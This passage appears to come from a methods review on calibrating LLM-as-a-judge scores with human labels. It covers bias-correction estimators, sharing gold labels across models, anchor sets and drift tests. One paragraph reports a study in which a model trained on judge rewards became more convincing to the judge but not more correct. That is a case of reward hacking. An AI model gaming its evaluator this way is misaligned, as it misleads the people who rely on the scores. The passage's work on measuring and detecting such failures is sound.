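A human label describes an output, so it stays valid when the judge changes. Suppose the team in the running example switches to a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The new judge passes 65% of the 10,000 target outputs. On the 200 gold outputs, it wrongly fails 6 and wrongly passes 16, so the mean residual is −0.05 and the corrected score is again 0.60. The team has to run the new judge on both sets, because the old judge's correction of −0.06 doesn't apply to the new judge's scores.

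Fiedler notes that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, advise teams to rerun evaluations on the same human-labelled data when the judge changes. Rerunning works only if the team has not used those gold labels to tune or choose the new judge.

### A new model with more persuasive mistakes

Suppose instead that the judge stays the same and the developers release a new model. As with the old model, 60% of its outputs are acceptable, but the unacceptable ones are more persuasive. The judge still passes 90% of the acceptable outputs, but its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The judge now passes 5,400 acceptable and 2,000 unacceptable outputs, so the raw score rises from 0.66 to 0.74.

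With the old gold sample, Rogan–Gladen gives (0.74 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.73, and the difference estimator gives 0.74 − 0.06 = 0.68. The old model's corrected score was 0.60, so the team reports a false gain of 13 points with the first method or 8 with the second.

If the team labeled a random sample of 200 outputs from the new model, it would find about 12 wrong fails and 40 wrong passes. The mean residual would be −0.14, and both estimators would return 0.60. Without labels from the new model, the team can't detect the problem, because a model with 73% acceptable outputs and the old error rates would also have a raw score of 0.74.

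Training a model against a judge can produce an extreme form of this failure. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school maths problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. A Rogan–Gladen correction using the error rates from before training would still put the trained model's accuracy above 0.8.

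### How a low J magnifies the error

Let q1 and q0 be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the old model, J their Youden's J, and q1′ and q0′ the rates on the new model. The new model's expected raw score is

p′ = q1′·θ + (1 − q0′)·(1 − θ).

The Rogan–Gladen estimate with the old rates is (p′ + q0 − 1)/J. With the correct rates it would equal θ, so subtracting θ leaves

**error = [θ·(q1′ − q1) + (1 − θ)·(q0 − q0′)] / J.**

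In the example, the numerator is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. This is the share of all outputs that are extra passes caused by the change in error rates, and it is also the difference estimator's error. Rogan–Gladen divides it by the old J of 0.60, which gives a false gain of 13 points. If the old J were 0.30, the false gain would be 27 points.

When a team corrects both models' scores with the same gold sample, most of the correction cancels out when the models are compared. The difference estimator subtracts 0.06 from both scores, so the corrected gain equals the raw gain. Rogan–Gladen divides the raw gain by J. The other methods also multiply it by a fixed number, as the table shows. The table's last column adds a new model that is truly better, with 80% acceptable outputs and unchanged error rates.

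| Method, with the old model's gold labels | Multiplier for the raw gain | Truth 0.60, persuasive mistakes | Truth 0.80, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J = 1.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Conditional calibration | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| PPI++ at its usual weight | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

All the multipliers are positive, so correcting scores with a shared gold sample can never change which of two models appears better. If the worse model appears better on raw scores, it will also appear better on corrected scores.

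The table also shows why PPI++ does not avoid the problem. For the new model, PPI++ adds λ times the raw gain to the average of the old human labels. The usual λ, about 0.63 here, suits a gold sample and target outputs that come from the same model. Across models, it recovers only 38% of a real gain, because the raw difference is already J times the true one and λ shrinks it again. Recovering the whole gain requires λ = 1/J, and Fiedler shows that this value turns the PPI++ formula into Rogan–Gladen exactly. In the example, 0.60 + (0.74 − 0.66)/0.60 is again 0.73. Any method that recovers the full difference from shared labels has to divide by J, so it also magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

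### Do error rates carry over between models?

The best evidence for sharing comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen AI models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models judged all the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges were very lenient, with sensitivities mostly above 96% and specificities mostly below 25%. The researchers fitted one sensitivity and one specificity per judge, anchored them with the human labels for some models, and estimated the share of valid feedback from the others.

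With no labelled models, the largest error was 15.8 points. With five labelled, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. But the six models were similar, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of their feedback valid, so guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by only about 2.3 points on average. Jain and colleagues themselves call stable error rates "a strong assumption".

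Larger comparisons suggest that the rates change as models improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then check one another's answers. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the checkers' specificity fell substantially and their sensitivity rose slightly. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in difficult open-ended maths, where three AI judges all caught errors by the weakest of them more easily than errors by the other two.

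Under the error formula, lower specificity and higher sensitivity both raise the new model's score, so error rates from an older, weaker model will tend to exaggerate progress. These studies used questions with definite answers, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect for qualities such as the tone of a customer-service reply.

### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true scores differed by five points. One set of simulations varied the judge's J but kept it 0.05 higher on the second model than on the first. With shared labels, Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true difference too rarely, even at moderate J, and the method's bias grew as J fell. Separate labels for each model removed much of that bias but gave wide intervals at low J. PPI++ with separate labels kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

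In the other set, the judge's J was 0.30 on the first model, and the gap between its J values on the two models grew from 0 to 0.30. Even with no gap, the raw comparison was biased, because a judge with a J of 0.30 shrinks a five-point difference to 1.5 points. The bias of Rogan–Gladen with shared labels grew with the gap. At a gap of 0.30, it had more bias and worse coverage than the raw scores.

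These simulations were a fairly mild test because they always kept sensitivity and specificity equal. Both rates rose together on the second model, and under the error formula the effects of those increases partly cancel. In the persuasive-errors example, only specificity changes, so no other change offsets its effect.

### The MMLU-Pro study

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the MMLU-Pro exam questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions in each subject served as the gold sample, and the rest as the test set.

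For the shared correction, Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model with labels and Gemma 3 as a challenger without labels. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split equally between the two models. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets. The gap in J is the judge's J on Gemma 3 minus its J on Qwen.

| Subject and judge | Gap in J | True difference | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | PPI++, separate labels |
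|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
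| Law, Mistral Large | −0.042 (−0.152 to 0.071) | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 (−0.071 to 0.374) | +0.011 (−0.077 to 0.103) |
| Law, Gemma 4 | −0.094 (−0.212 to 0.026) | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 (−0.177 to 0.011) | +0.010 (−0.076 to 0.096) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | −0.104 (−0.245 to 0.038) | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 (0.122 to 0.319) | +0.044 (−0.049 to 0.133) |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | −0.062 (−0.176 to 0.047) | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 (−0.046 to 0.108) | +0.055 (−0.039 to 0.148) |

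In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 22 points behind with the other judge. Both intervals exclude zero. The raw scores had already wrongly put Gemma 3 behind, and the correction enlarged the error. With Mistral Large, the correction divided the raw difference of −0.127 by Qwen's J of 0.382.

The judges' errors here were the reverse of those in the persuasive-errors example. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, while its specificity was similar (0.395 for Qwen and 0.348 for Gemma 3). Because Mistral Large was too strict with Gemma 3's correct answers, using Qwen's error rates made Gemma 3 look far worse than it was.

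On maths, the true difference between the models was only 0.3 points. J was moderate for both models and both intervals for the gap in J included zero, so the diagnostics didn't clearly indicate a problem. With both judges, the shared correction still placed Gemma 3 behind with high confidence. With Mistral Large, it underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy by 0.073, and Fiedler attributes 0.054 of that to the difference in error rates and the rest to chance.

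### What the gap in J can miss

Fiedler recommends checking both J and the gap in J before trusting a shared correction, and considers it necessary but not sufficient that the gap's interval includes zero. The table supports that caution, because the gap's interval included zero in six of the eight comparisons, but the shared correction's interval missed the true difference in four of those six.

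Small samples are one reason. In the persuasive-errors example, J falls from 0.60 to 0.40. With 200 gold labels for the old model and 100 for the new one, the estimated change in J would be about −0.20 ± 0.21. That interval just includes zero, even though the shared correction produces a false gain of 13 points.

The gap in J can also be zero when both error rates have changed. If a judge becomes more lenient on a new model, so that sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 1.00 and specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.60, J stays at 0.60. Rogan–Gladen with the old rates would then give 0.77 for a model whose true score is 0.60. Something similar happened in engineering with Mistral Large. Specificity was 0.159 lower on Gemma 3 (interval 0.073 to 0.245), but slightly higher sensitivity partly offset this, and the interval for the gap in J included zero. The shared correction gave +0.208 when the true value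 was +0.012. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, in addition to J.

*ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a related measure that is closer to what biases the difference estimator. It calculates how far a judge's average mark exceeds the human average for each of three models, then reports the highest of these figures minus the lowest. In the persuasive-errors example, the judge's excess is 0.06 for the old model and 0.14 for the new one, so the measure is 0.08, which equals the difference estimator's false gain.

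### The limits of PPI++

PPI++ with separate labels did best in Fiedler's study. It used no more labels than the shared correction, and its interval contained the true difference in seven of the eight comparisons. But the intervals were wide, and outside biology they all included zero, so those comparisons could not show which model was better.

In biology, PPI++ picked the right winner but estimated its lead at 14 or 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals but barely changed the estimates, so both intervals then excluded the true difference. The likely cause is an unlucky gold sample. PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers when the judge is poor, and Gemma 3's lead was probably larger on the gold third of the questions than on the rest. The estimates for the two judges used the same gold questions, so their agreement is not independent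 confirmation.

Rogan–Gladen with separate labels fared worse. In biology with Mistral Large, it estimated the difference at −0.002, with an interval from −0.635 to 0.528.

### What each side assumes

Lee and colleagues argue for reusing labels. They assume that the judge's chance of passing an output depends only on the output's true label, because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt on the gold sample and the target outputs. Under this assumption, a new model differs from the old one only in how many of its answers are acceptable, and Rogan–Gladen can handle this label shift.

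Fiedler objects that the same judge with the same prompt can still make different mistakes on different models. The results of Lee and colleagues don't contradict this, because their simulations fixed the error rates in advance and their test on Chatbot Arena took each model's gold labels from that model's own comparisons. They also acknowledge that length, style or prompt type can change the judge's behaviour. Using separate gold labels for each model avoids assuming that the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them, but each model's gold sample still has to represent its own target outputs.

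An intermediate approach is to model what makes the judge err. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ANCHOR, a method for judges that choose the better of two answers. From old human and judge votes, ANCHOR estimates how strongly each judge responds to real differences in quality and how features of the answers, such as length or formatting, affect its verdict. It uses these estimates to place a new model on the human rating scale without any human votes on that model. ANCHOR can adjust for persuasive answers if they have recognizable features that also occur in the old data, but if they are persuasive in a way the features don't capture, it makes the same kind of error as simpler sharing methods.

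In a test on 20 Chatbot Arena models, each treated in turn as new, ANCHOR's estimated rank was wrong by 0.55 places on average. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the human-based rating for only 14 of the 20 models. Some of those misses may reflect uncertainty in the human ratings, which the intervals don't account for. More judge votes would not fully solve the problem, because the number of old human votes also limits the precision of the rating scale.

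### Shared or separate labels

Giving each of ten models its own 200 labels takes 2,000 labels, compared with 200 for a shared sample. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the feedback from five models took about 200 person-hours. A better correction formula can't reduce this work by much. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that bias correction cannot cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the models it scores.

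The next table shows what extra labels buy in the persuasive-errors example, assuming 10,000 judge-scored outputs per model and independent samples.

| Gold labels, old / new model | Method | Estimated gain (truth: 0) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 0 | Rogan–Gladen, shared | +0.13 | ± 0.03 |
| 100 / 100 | PPI++, separate | 0.00 | ± 0.11 |
| 200 / 100 | PPI++, separate | 0.00 | ± 0.10 |
| 200 / 200 | PPI++, separate | 0.00 | ± 0.08 |

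The shared correction looks much more precise because both models use the same estimated error rates, so most of the uncertainty in those rates cancels. Its margin of error is calculated as if the true rates were the same for both models.

Checking that possibility uses up much of the saving from reusing labels, because people have to label some of the new model's outputs to estimate the judge's error rates on it. The team could use those labels for a separate correction anyway. Fiedler suggests first checking that the error rates are stable, and sharing labels only in later evaluations of the same judge and models. That can save money when a team scores the same few models every month, but it doesn't help with a new model whose outputs nobody has labelled.

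The larger a new model's raw difference, the more the error rates would have to change to explain it. If 60% of outputs are acceptable and 40% are not, a 5-point fall in specificity could explain a raw gain of 2 points, but a gain of 20 points would take a 50-point fall. In Fiedler's study, the two models' rates differed by up to 16 points in specificity and 24 in sensitivity. With the same 60/40 split, that sensitivity gap alone would move the raw score by about 14 points. A shared sample may therefore be enough to screen out a much worse model, but not to choose between two close ones.

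Comparing models with similar scores takes many labels. With the running example's judge and equal error rates on both models, estimating the difference to within ± 0.05 takes about 470 labels per model. Fewer may be enough if both models answer the same prompts and people label both answers, because prompts that are easy or hard for both models add less noise to the comparison.

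## Keeping a fixed anchor set while monitoring over time

Suppose the team in the running example scores 10,000 new outputs every month. The judge passes 66% in the first month and 60% in the second. The system may have become worse, the judge may have changed, or users may be asking for different things. The team can't tell from the raw score alone which of these happened, or whether to roll back a release or measure the judge's errors again.

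The judge is often a model that another company runs and can update without notice. To detect changes, evaluators keep a fixed set of outputs and their human labels, called an *anchor set*, and repeatedly rescore the outputs with the current judge.

### What anchors can and cannot show

Suppose the team keeps the 200 gold outputs from the first month as its anchors. The table gives four scenarios for the second month. In the third row, the judge's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 on all outputs. In the fourth, the judge hasn't changed, but users now ask more technical questions, and the judge passes only 80% of the acceptable answers to them. The last column shows the difference estimator's result with the anchors as the gold sample.

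| Second month | True share acceptable | Judge's pass rate, new outputs | Judge's pass rate, anchors | Score corrected with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| System became worse | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Judge became stricter | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Traffic changed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting change in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge, which here includes its prompt, its settings and the code that reads its answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between judges. Their code recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round answer and did not log these cases, so they could not tell how much of the later change in verdicts came from the debate itself.

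A worse system and changed traffic both give a pass rate of 0.60 on new outputs and 0.66 on anchors, so the anchors can't be used to tell which one occurred. The corrected score is 0.54 in both cases, which is 0.04 too high for the worse system and 0.06 too low for the changed traffic. Rogan–Gladen gives 0.50 for both, which is right only for the worse system. People have to label some of the second month's outputs to tell the two cases apart. The anchors represent only the outputs of the month they came from, so they can't serve as the gold sample for current traffic.

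When a judge model changes, its scores can shift by a different amount on the anchors than on other outputs. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score machine-learning research proposals. The proposals included 48 anchors, half of them chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, and a larger pool of others. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool, where the interval included zero. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, the shift was almost the same on both sets.

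The Gemma result arose because the anchors had a different mix of weak and strong proposals from the pool. In the pool, the new version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did and strong proposals 0.43 higher, so the average change depends on the mix. Anchors drawn at random match the traffic's mix at first, but stop matching it when the traffic changes.

Checking only a judge's average score can also miss a serious failure. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. Its average score was higher than its predecessor's, so a team that checked only the average would have thought it was just more lenient. Evaluators should also check the spread of the scores or, with yes-or-no labels, sensitivity and specificity separately.

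A team also cannot assume that a newer judge is better. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between a judge and the next larger or newer model in its family. Only two showed accuracy gains that were unlikely to be due to chance, and both came from the same step up in size between two small models.

When a team knows that the judge has changed, it can rescore all the anchors at once and compare each anchor's old and new labels. In the third row of the table, 12 acceptable anchors that used to pass now fail. If no other label changes, chance would rarely produce 12 changes in the same direction (p ≈ 0.0005). Real judges also change some labels when only the random seed differs, so it also helps to run the old version twice. Zhang and Yang did this and found that switching versions reordered the proposals more than rerunning the same version did.

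### Li's method for attributing a fall

Unannounced changes require continuous checks. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a four-step method for a team that pays for a strong judge on only some outputs. A cheap model scores every output, the strong judge scores a random 30%, and the two sets of scores are combined much as in prediction-powered inference, with the strong judge in place of people.

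1. *Set a baseline.* Before monitoring starts, the strong judge scores every anchor. The baseline is the average gap between its scores and the human labels. The judge may be biased at this point, because the method looks only for changes in the gap.
2. *Rescore anchors at intervals.* After every fifth output, the current judge rescores one anchor drawn at random.
3. *Run two tests.* The anchor test checks whether the gap has moved in either direction. The main test checks whether the judge's average score on new outputs has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level.
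4. *Assign blame.* If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it (the *guard window*), the verdict is "judge". If the main alarm comes and the anchor test stays quiet throughout the window, the verdict is "system".

When both the judge and the system have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because the main test relies on the judge's scores. The team then has to remeasure the judge's errors before drawing a conclusion about the system. "System" here covers any change in the new outputs, including a change in traffic, so the method doesn't separate the second and fourth rows of the table either.

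Both tests work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the anchor test, the bettor's wealth starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap),

where the gaps are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This version detects a stricter judge, and a second one with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results, and a cap on λ keeps the wealth from becoming negative.

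If the judge hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. Li runs ten such bets, one for each direction on each of five rating scales, and raises the alarm when the wealth in any of them reaches 100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the team checks.

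An ordinary z-test at the 5% level has no such guarantee when a team repeats it after every new anchor score, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR, a set of rated summaries. Li ran 60 simulated streams per condition, each with 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300. The real judge change was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The simulated judge change lowered scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

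| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Real judge change detected: 200 anchors, one rescored every 5 outputs | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Real judge change detected: 50 anchors, one every 20 outputs | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Simulated judge change blamed on the system: 200 anchors, one every 5 | 0 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Simulated judge change blamed on the system: 50 anchors, one every 20 | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
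| False alarms with no change: Li's anchor test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no change: repeated z-tests | 75% | 67% |

With too few anchor scores, the method usually gave the wrong verdict on the simulated change. The judge's harsher scores triggered the main test about 300 outputs before the anchor test, so the method usually concluded that the system had become worse. A team that samples more outputs for the main test also has to rescore anchors more often, or the main test will still be triggered first.

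The real version change never led to a "system" verdict, partly because the main test detects only falls and the new judge was slightly more lenient, by up to 0.07 on the same scale. Li's harder test gave the original judge a stricter prompt. Only the judge changed in 60 streams, and the system also became worse in another 60. On HelpSteer2, the verdict was wrongly "system" in 29 of the 120 streams with a guard window of 50 outputs, and in 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, the count fell from 5 to 0. The wider window delays a "system" verdict, but it did not increase the number of false "judge" verdicts.

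Detection is also slow. The median delay for the real version change was 498 outputs on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. In the running example, the formula's estimate is that detecting the stricter judge would take about 400 rescored anchors, or 2,000 outputs if one anchor is rescored for every five outputs. The lack of an alarm does not prove that nothing has changed. When only the system became worse, the verdict was correct in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 of 60 TL;DR streams, and most of the other streams produced no alarm.

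### When the human labels age

Li's method assumes that the human labels on the anchors stay correct. Although the outputs never change, the labels can become outdated if the team revises its definition of "acceptable".

Suppose the team adds a rule that answers must cite a source. Under the new rule, 5% of all outputs change from acceptable to unacceptable, all of which the judge had passed, so the true share of acceptable outputs falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If the team doesn't change the judge's prompt, the anchor test detects no change, and the old labels still give a corrected score of 0.60.

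If the team adds the rule to the prompt and the judge applies it perfectly, the raw score falls to 0.61. Under the old labels, the outputs that the judge newly fails count as judge mistakes, so the mean residual changes from −0.06 to −0.01 and the corrected score is again 0.60. The anchor test would eventually report a judge change, although the judge is following the new rule and the labels are out of date. The remedy in both cases is to relabel the anchors under the new rubric and set a new baseline.

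Graders' standards can also change without anyone deciding to change them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this problem *criteria drift* after observing nine practitioners grade AI outputs. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first rejected any answer that listed anything but proper nouns, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice reported giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. The paper warns that any change to the system being evaluated can cause this drift, because people form their criteria partly in response to the outputs they see.

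Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual ratings were much less stable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. Between the two rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings. Its new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared after subtracting the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

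Category labels can shift too. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items twice without knowing it. One kept the original label on 61 items and the other on 67, and only 7 and 2 of their changes, respectively, moved an item into or out of the category "annoying". One annotator called 5.6% of recent items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The items came in random order and the rate was steady within each batch, which suggests the annotator's standard changed between sessions.

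A change of labellers can affect scores more than a change in the system. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyzed human scores from a production programme that reviewed an AI agent in fortnightly batches. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batches and reviewers together explained 16.2%. If a strict reviewer leaves, the average score can rise even though the agent is the same. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer across all batches, so the team can estimate how strict each reviewer is.

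Overlapping reviewers won't reveal a change they all share. To detect one, a team can mix some old anchors, unmarked, into the reviewers' queue. The outputs are the same as before, so a systematic change in the labels must come from the reviewers or the rubric. If reviewers change one label in ten at random, 50 hidden repeats measure a shift in their pass rate only to within about ±0.09.

### Fresh labels each month

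The team needs the frozen anchors to detect changes in the judge and fresh labels to correct the current score. A monthly routine could have four parts:

- *Rescore the anchors* with the current judge, either continuously or just before calculating the month's score.
- *Label a fresh random sample* of the month's outputs, and use it to correct the month's score.
- *Add hidden repeats* to the reviewers' queue to check whether their standard has changed.
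- *Record the versions* of the evaluated model, the judge, its prompt and the rubric with every score and label. Jarmak points out that a provider can replace a model without changing its public name, so the record should include the exact release where the provider discloses it.

The size of the fresh sample determines how precise each month's score is. In the running example, the residual has a standard deviation of 0.42, so the standard error is about 0.42/√n for n fresh labels. The last column of the table compares two months with n fresh labels each.

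| Fresh labels per month | Standard error | 95% margin for one month | 95% margin for the change between two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.059 | ± 0.117 | ± 0.165 |
| 100 | 0.042 | ± 0.083 | ± 0.117 |
| 200 | 0.030 | ± 0.059 | ± 0.083 |
| 400 | 0.021 | ± 0.042 | ± 0.060 |

With 50 labels a month, a team usually couldn't distinguish a real fall of ten points from noise. The team would need about 280 labels each month for an 80% chance of detecting it.

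Pooling four months of 50 labels each gives the same standard error as 200 labels in one month, 0.030, but the narrower interval is valid only if the mean residual stayed the same over all four months. Suppose the traffic change from the first table happens in the fourth month, so the mean residual is −0.06 for three months and then zero. The pooled correction is −0.045, so the fourth month's corrected score is 0.555 instead of 0.60, and its 95% interval contains the true value only about 70% of the time. With 200 labels a month, the pooled interval is narrower but its centre is still off by 0.045, so it contains the true value only about 20% of the time.

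An anchor test that detects no change doesn't justify pooling residuals from different months, because it doesn't measure changes in traffic. The mean residual can also shift when the system's quality changes, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, it changes from −0.06 to −0.10 when the share of acceptable outputs falls from 0.60 to 0.50. A change of judge is easier to handle, because the team can run the new judge on the earlier months' labelled outputs and pool the new residuals.

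The anchor set needs occasional replacement. Jarmak notes that a fixed test set can become outdated, since users' tasks change and developers may tune their systems to cases they see repeatedly. Before retiring old anchors, the team should have the same judge score both the old and new sets for a while. Otherwise, a change in the anchor results could come from either the judge or the new items. Each month's random gold sample is a convenient source of new anchors, provided nobody has used it to tune the judge.

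### What production teams do

The most detailed public account of such a routine comes from Meta. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how the company evaluates AI agents that answer customers for businesses. An LLM judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions.

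Meta separates its test sets much as the monthly routine above does. It tests new releases of the judge on a static set labelled to match expert judgment. It adds new examples from the disputed conversations to another set, which it uses to test reviewers every two weeks and to place unannounced test items in their normal work. These tests led Meta to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. Luo and Gao say teams should re-estimate Youden's J after any change to the product, traffic, guidelines, reference labels, judge prompt or underlying model.

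Meta had used its panel of judges for more than a year before auditing it against independently reviewed labels on live traffic. The audit found that the judges did no better than chance on failures caused by the agent's own limitations (J = −0.022), although the metrics for the panel's individual parts had looked acceptable. In later audits J rose to 0.55. Guidelines, judges, reviewer training and audit samples all changed during this time, so the increase can't be attributed to any one change.

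Progress later levelled off, and on one measure the judge lost about two fifths of its earlier gain. The human labels then matched the audit labels on every measure. Luo and Gao conclude that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, and they advise against reporting a J for the reviewers after that point.

Jarmak recommends that the continuing human sample include ordinary cases as well as flagged and borderline ones, because a sample of only disputed cases misses the mistakes that both sides share.

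## Testing whether a gold sample still fits, and reporting the result

A team that can't label a full gold sample for every month, model or language still has to label some of the new outputs to find out whether an old correction works. A few labels are enough to detect a very large error, but usually not one of five or ten points.

### The mean-residual test

Landesberg and Narayan make this check a standard step in their framework, Causal Judge Evaluation. It has four parts:

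1. Fit the correction on the old gold sample.
2. Draw a small random sample of outputs from the new setting and label them.
3. Subtract each output's corrected judge score from its true label, and average the results.
4. Test whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

If the test finds no difference, the team reuses the old correction. Otherwise, the team either fits a new correction on labels from the new setting or stops reporting an absolute score there.

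In the running example, the old correction lowers the judge's average by 0.06. The new model with persuasive mistakes has a mean residual of −0.14, so an average error of −0.08 remains after the correction. By the bias identity, the corrected score is therefore too high by exactly 0.08, at 0.68 instead of 0.60. The test thus measures the bias itself, whereas comparing topics, lengths or values of J measures only possible causes of bias.

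For their benchmark, Landesberg and Narayan had five systems answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The systems were a Llama model, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. They fitted the correction on the first system and tested it on the other four. Three passed, but the deliberately bad system had a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.001), so its corrected score was 0.31 too high. It still ranked last, so they kept the ranking and withheld only its absolute score. Comparing the prompts would not have detected the problem, since all five systems answered the same ones.

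GPT-5, not people, supplied the trusted labels in this benchmark, so the test showed only that the relation between a cheap judge's scores and an expensive judge's had changed. If both judges overrated long answers equally, the mean residual would stay at zero and the test would miss the problem. A 31-point shift is also easy to detect, since with the running example's residuals, about 15 labels would give an 80% chance of finding it.

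A smaller experiment on code used unit tests as the ground truth. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006). Landesberg and Narayan advise against letting a model judge its own outputs without this residual test.

Errors in the correction can average to zero even when the correction is wrong for particular groups of outputs. Suppose the old correction is 8 points too low for short answers and 8 points too high for long ones, and each group makes up half of the outputs. The test passes and the overall score is right, but a separate score for long answers is wrong, and the overall score also becomes wrong if the share of long answers changes. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also testing each tenth of the judge's score range, which takes many more labels.

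### How many labels the test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a remaining error of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of fresh labels is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the residual. With σ = 0.42, as in the running example, this gives about 138 labels for a 10-point error and about 553 for a 5-point error.

| Fresh labels | 95% margin on the remaining error | Chance of detecting 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
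|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ± 0.150 | 10% | 26% | 74% |
| 50 | ± 0.116 | 13% | 39% | 92% |
| 138 | ± 0.070 | 29% | 80% | over 99% |
| 200 | ± 0.058 | 39% | 92% | over 99% |
| 553 | ± 0.035 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

A pass on 30 labels is therefore weak evidence, because the test would also pass three times out of four if the correction were wrong by 10 points. The 50 to 200 labels that Landesberg and Narayan recommend are enough to catch large errors, but a test with 200 would still miss a 5-point error more than half the time.

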